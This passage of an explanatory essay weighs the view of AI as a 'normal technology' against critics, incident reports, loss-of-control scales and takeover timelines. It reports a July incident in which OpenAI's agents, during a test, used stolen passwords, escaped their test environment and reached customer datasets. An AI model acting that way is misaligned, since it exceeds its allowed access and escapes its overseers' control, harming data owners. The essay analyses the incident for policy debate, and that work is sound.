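Critics doubt that the precedents apply. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Even if safety depends on institutions, those institutions may fall short. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call governments' investment in resilience underwhelming and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

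The July incident is the best recent test of this view, and some of it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. According to 4o4-AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they hold that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, without any customers or slow adoption, so an institution that acts only when a product goes on sale would have acted too late.

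In other respects the incident fits their view well. Recorded Future treats it as a failure of control as much as an advance in capability. The agents needed stolen passwords and a way out of their test environment, and better safeguards might have prevented both. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted in Scientific American, denies that this was really a case of an AI running amok.

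Institutions can't learn from incidents they never hear about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that Europe's legal duty to report such incidents has important gaps, and gives two other cases from 2026 that came to light late, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents at level 2 of its scale for loss of control. It leaves open whether the leading companies' models have all crossed the same capability threshold.

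### Soon, ever and this type of system

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mainly about the near future. In their 2025 essay, they reject the possibility of a sudden leap in capability, so they decline to imagine a world much further ahead. A reader can accept all of this and still worry about 2050. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* observes that Narayanan seems to expect AI eventually to take over many kinds of work, including most of the decisions of an executive like Tim Cook. If that happens, its power will come from authority that people gave it willingly. The law review site Jotwell interprets the pair as saying that laws against AGI catastrophes would be premature, which is also a claim about timing.

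80,000 Hours thinks that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The poor reliability and missing memory of current systems are some evidence against a catastrophe next year, because it would have to come from systems much like today's. They are little evidence against a catastrophe ten years from now, since systems may have neither weakness by then.

Ahmed's argument is about systems that learn only by induction. If Larson is right that induction can never produce abduction, these systems will never match human intelligence. But Larson allows that a theory of abduction might one day make a different kind of AI possible. Ahmed goes further and calls AGI a fantasy, a claim that would require an argument about every possible design. What language models did in 2025 and 2026 can't establish whether AGI is possible.

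People could choose to build systems like Drexler's services or the bounded agents of Hyland and colleagues. Showing that a safer type of system exists helps anyone deciding what to build or regulate, but it is reassuring about the future only if companies choose that type. So far, most of the money has gone into broad models that can act on their own.

For groups of agents, the timing may depend less on how capable each agent is than on how much work it takes to connect them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse as long as each new connection takes engineering work. If common standards removed almost all of that work, the network could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards for it, even if no individual model improved.
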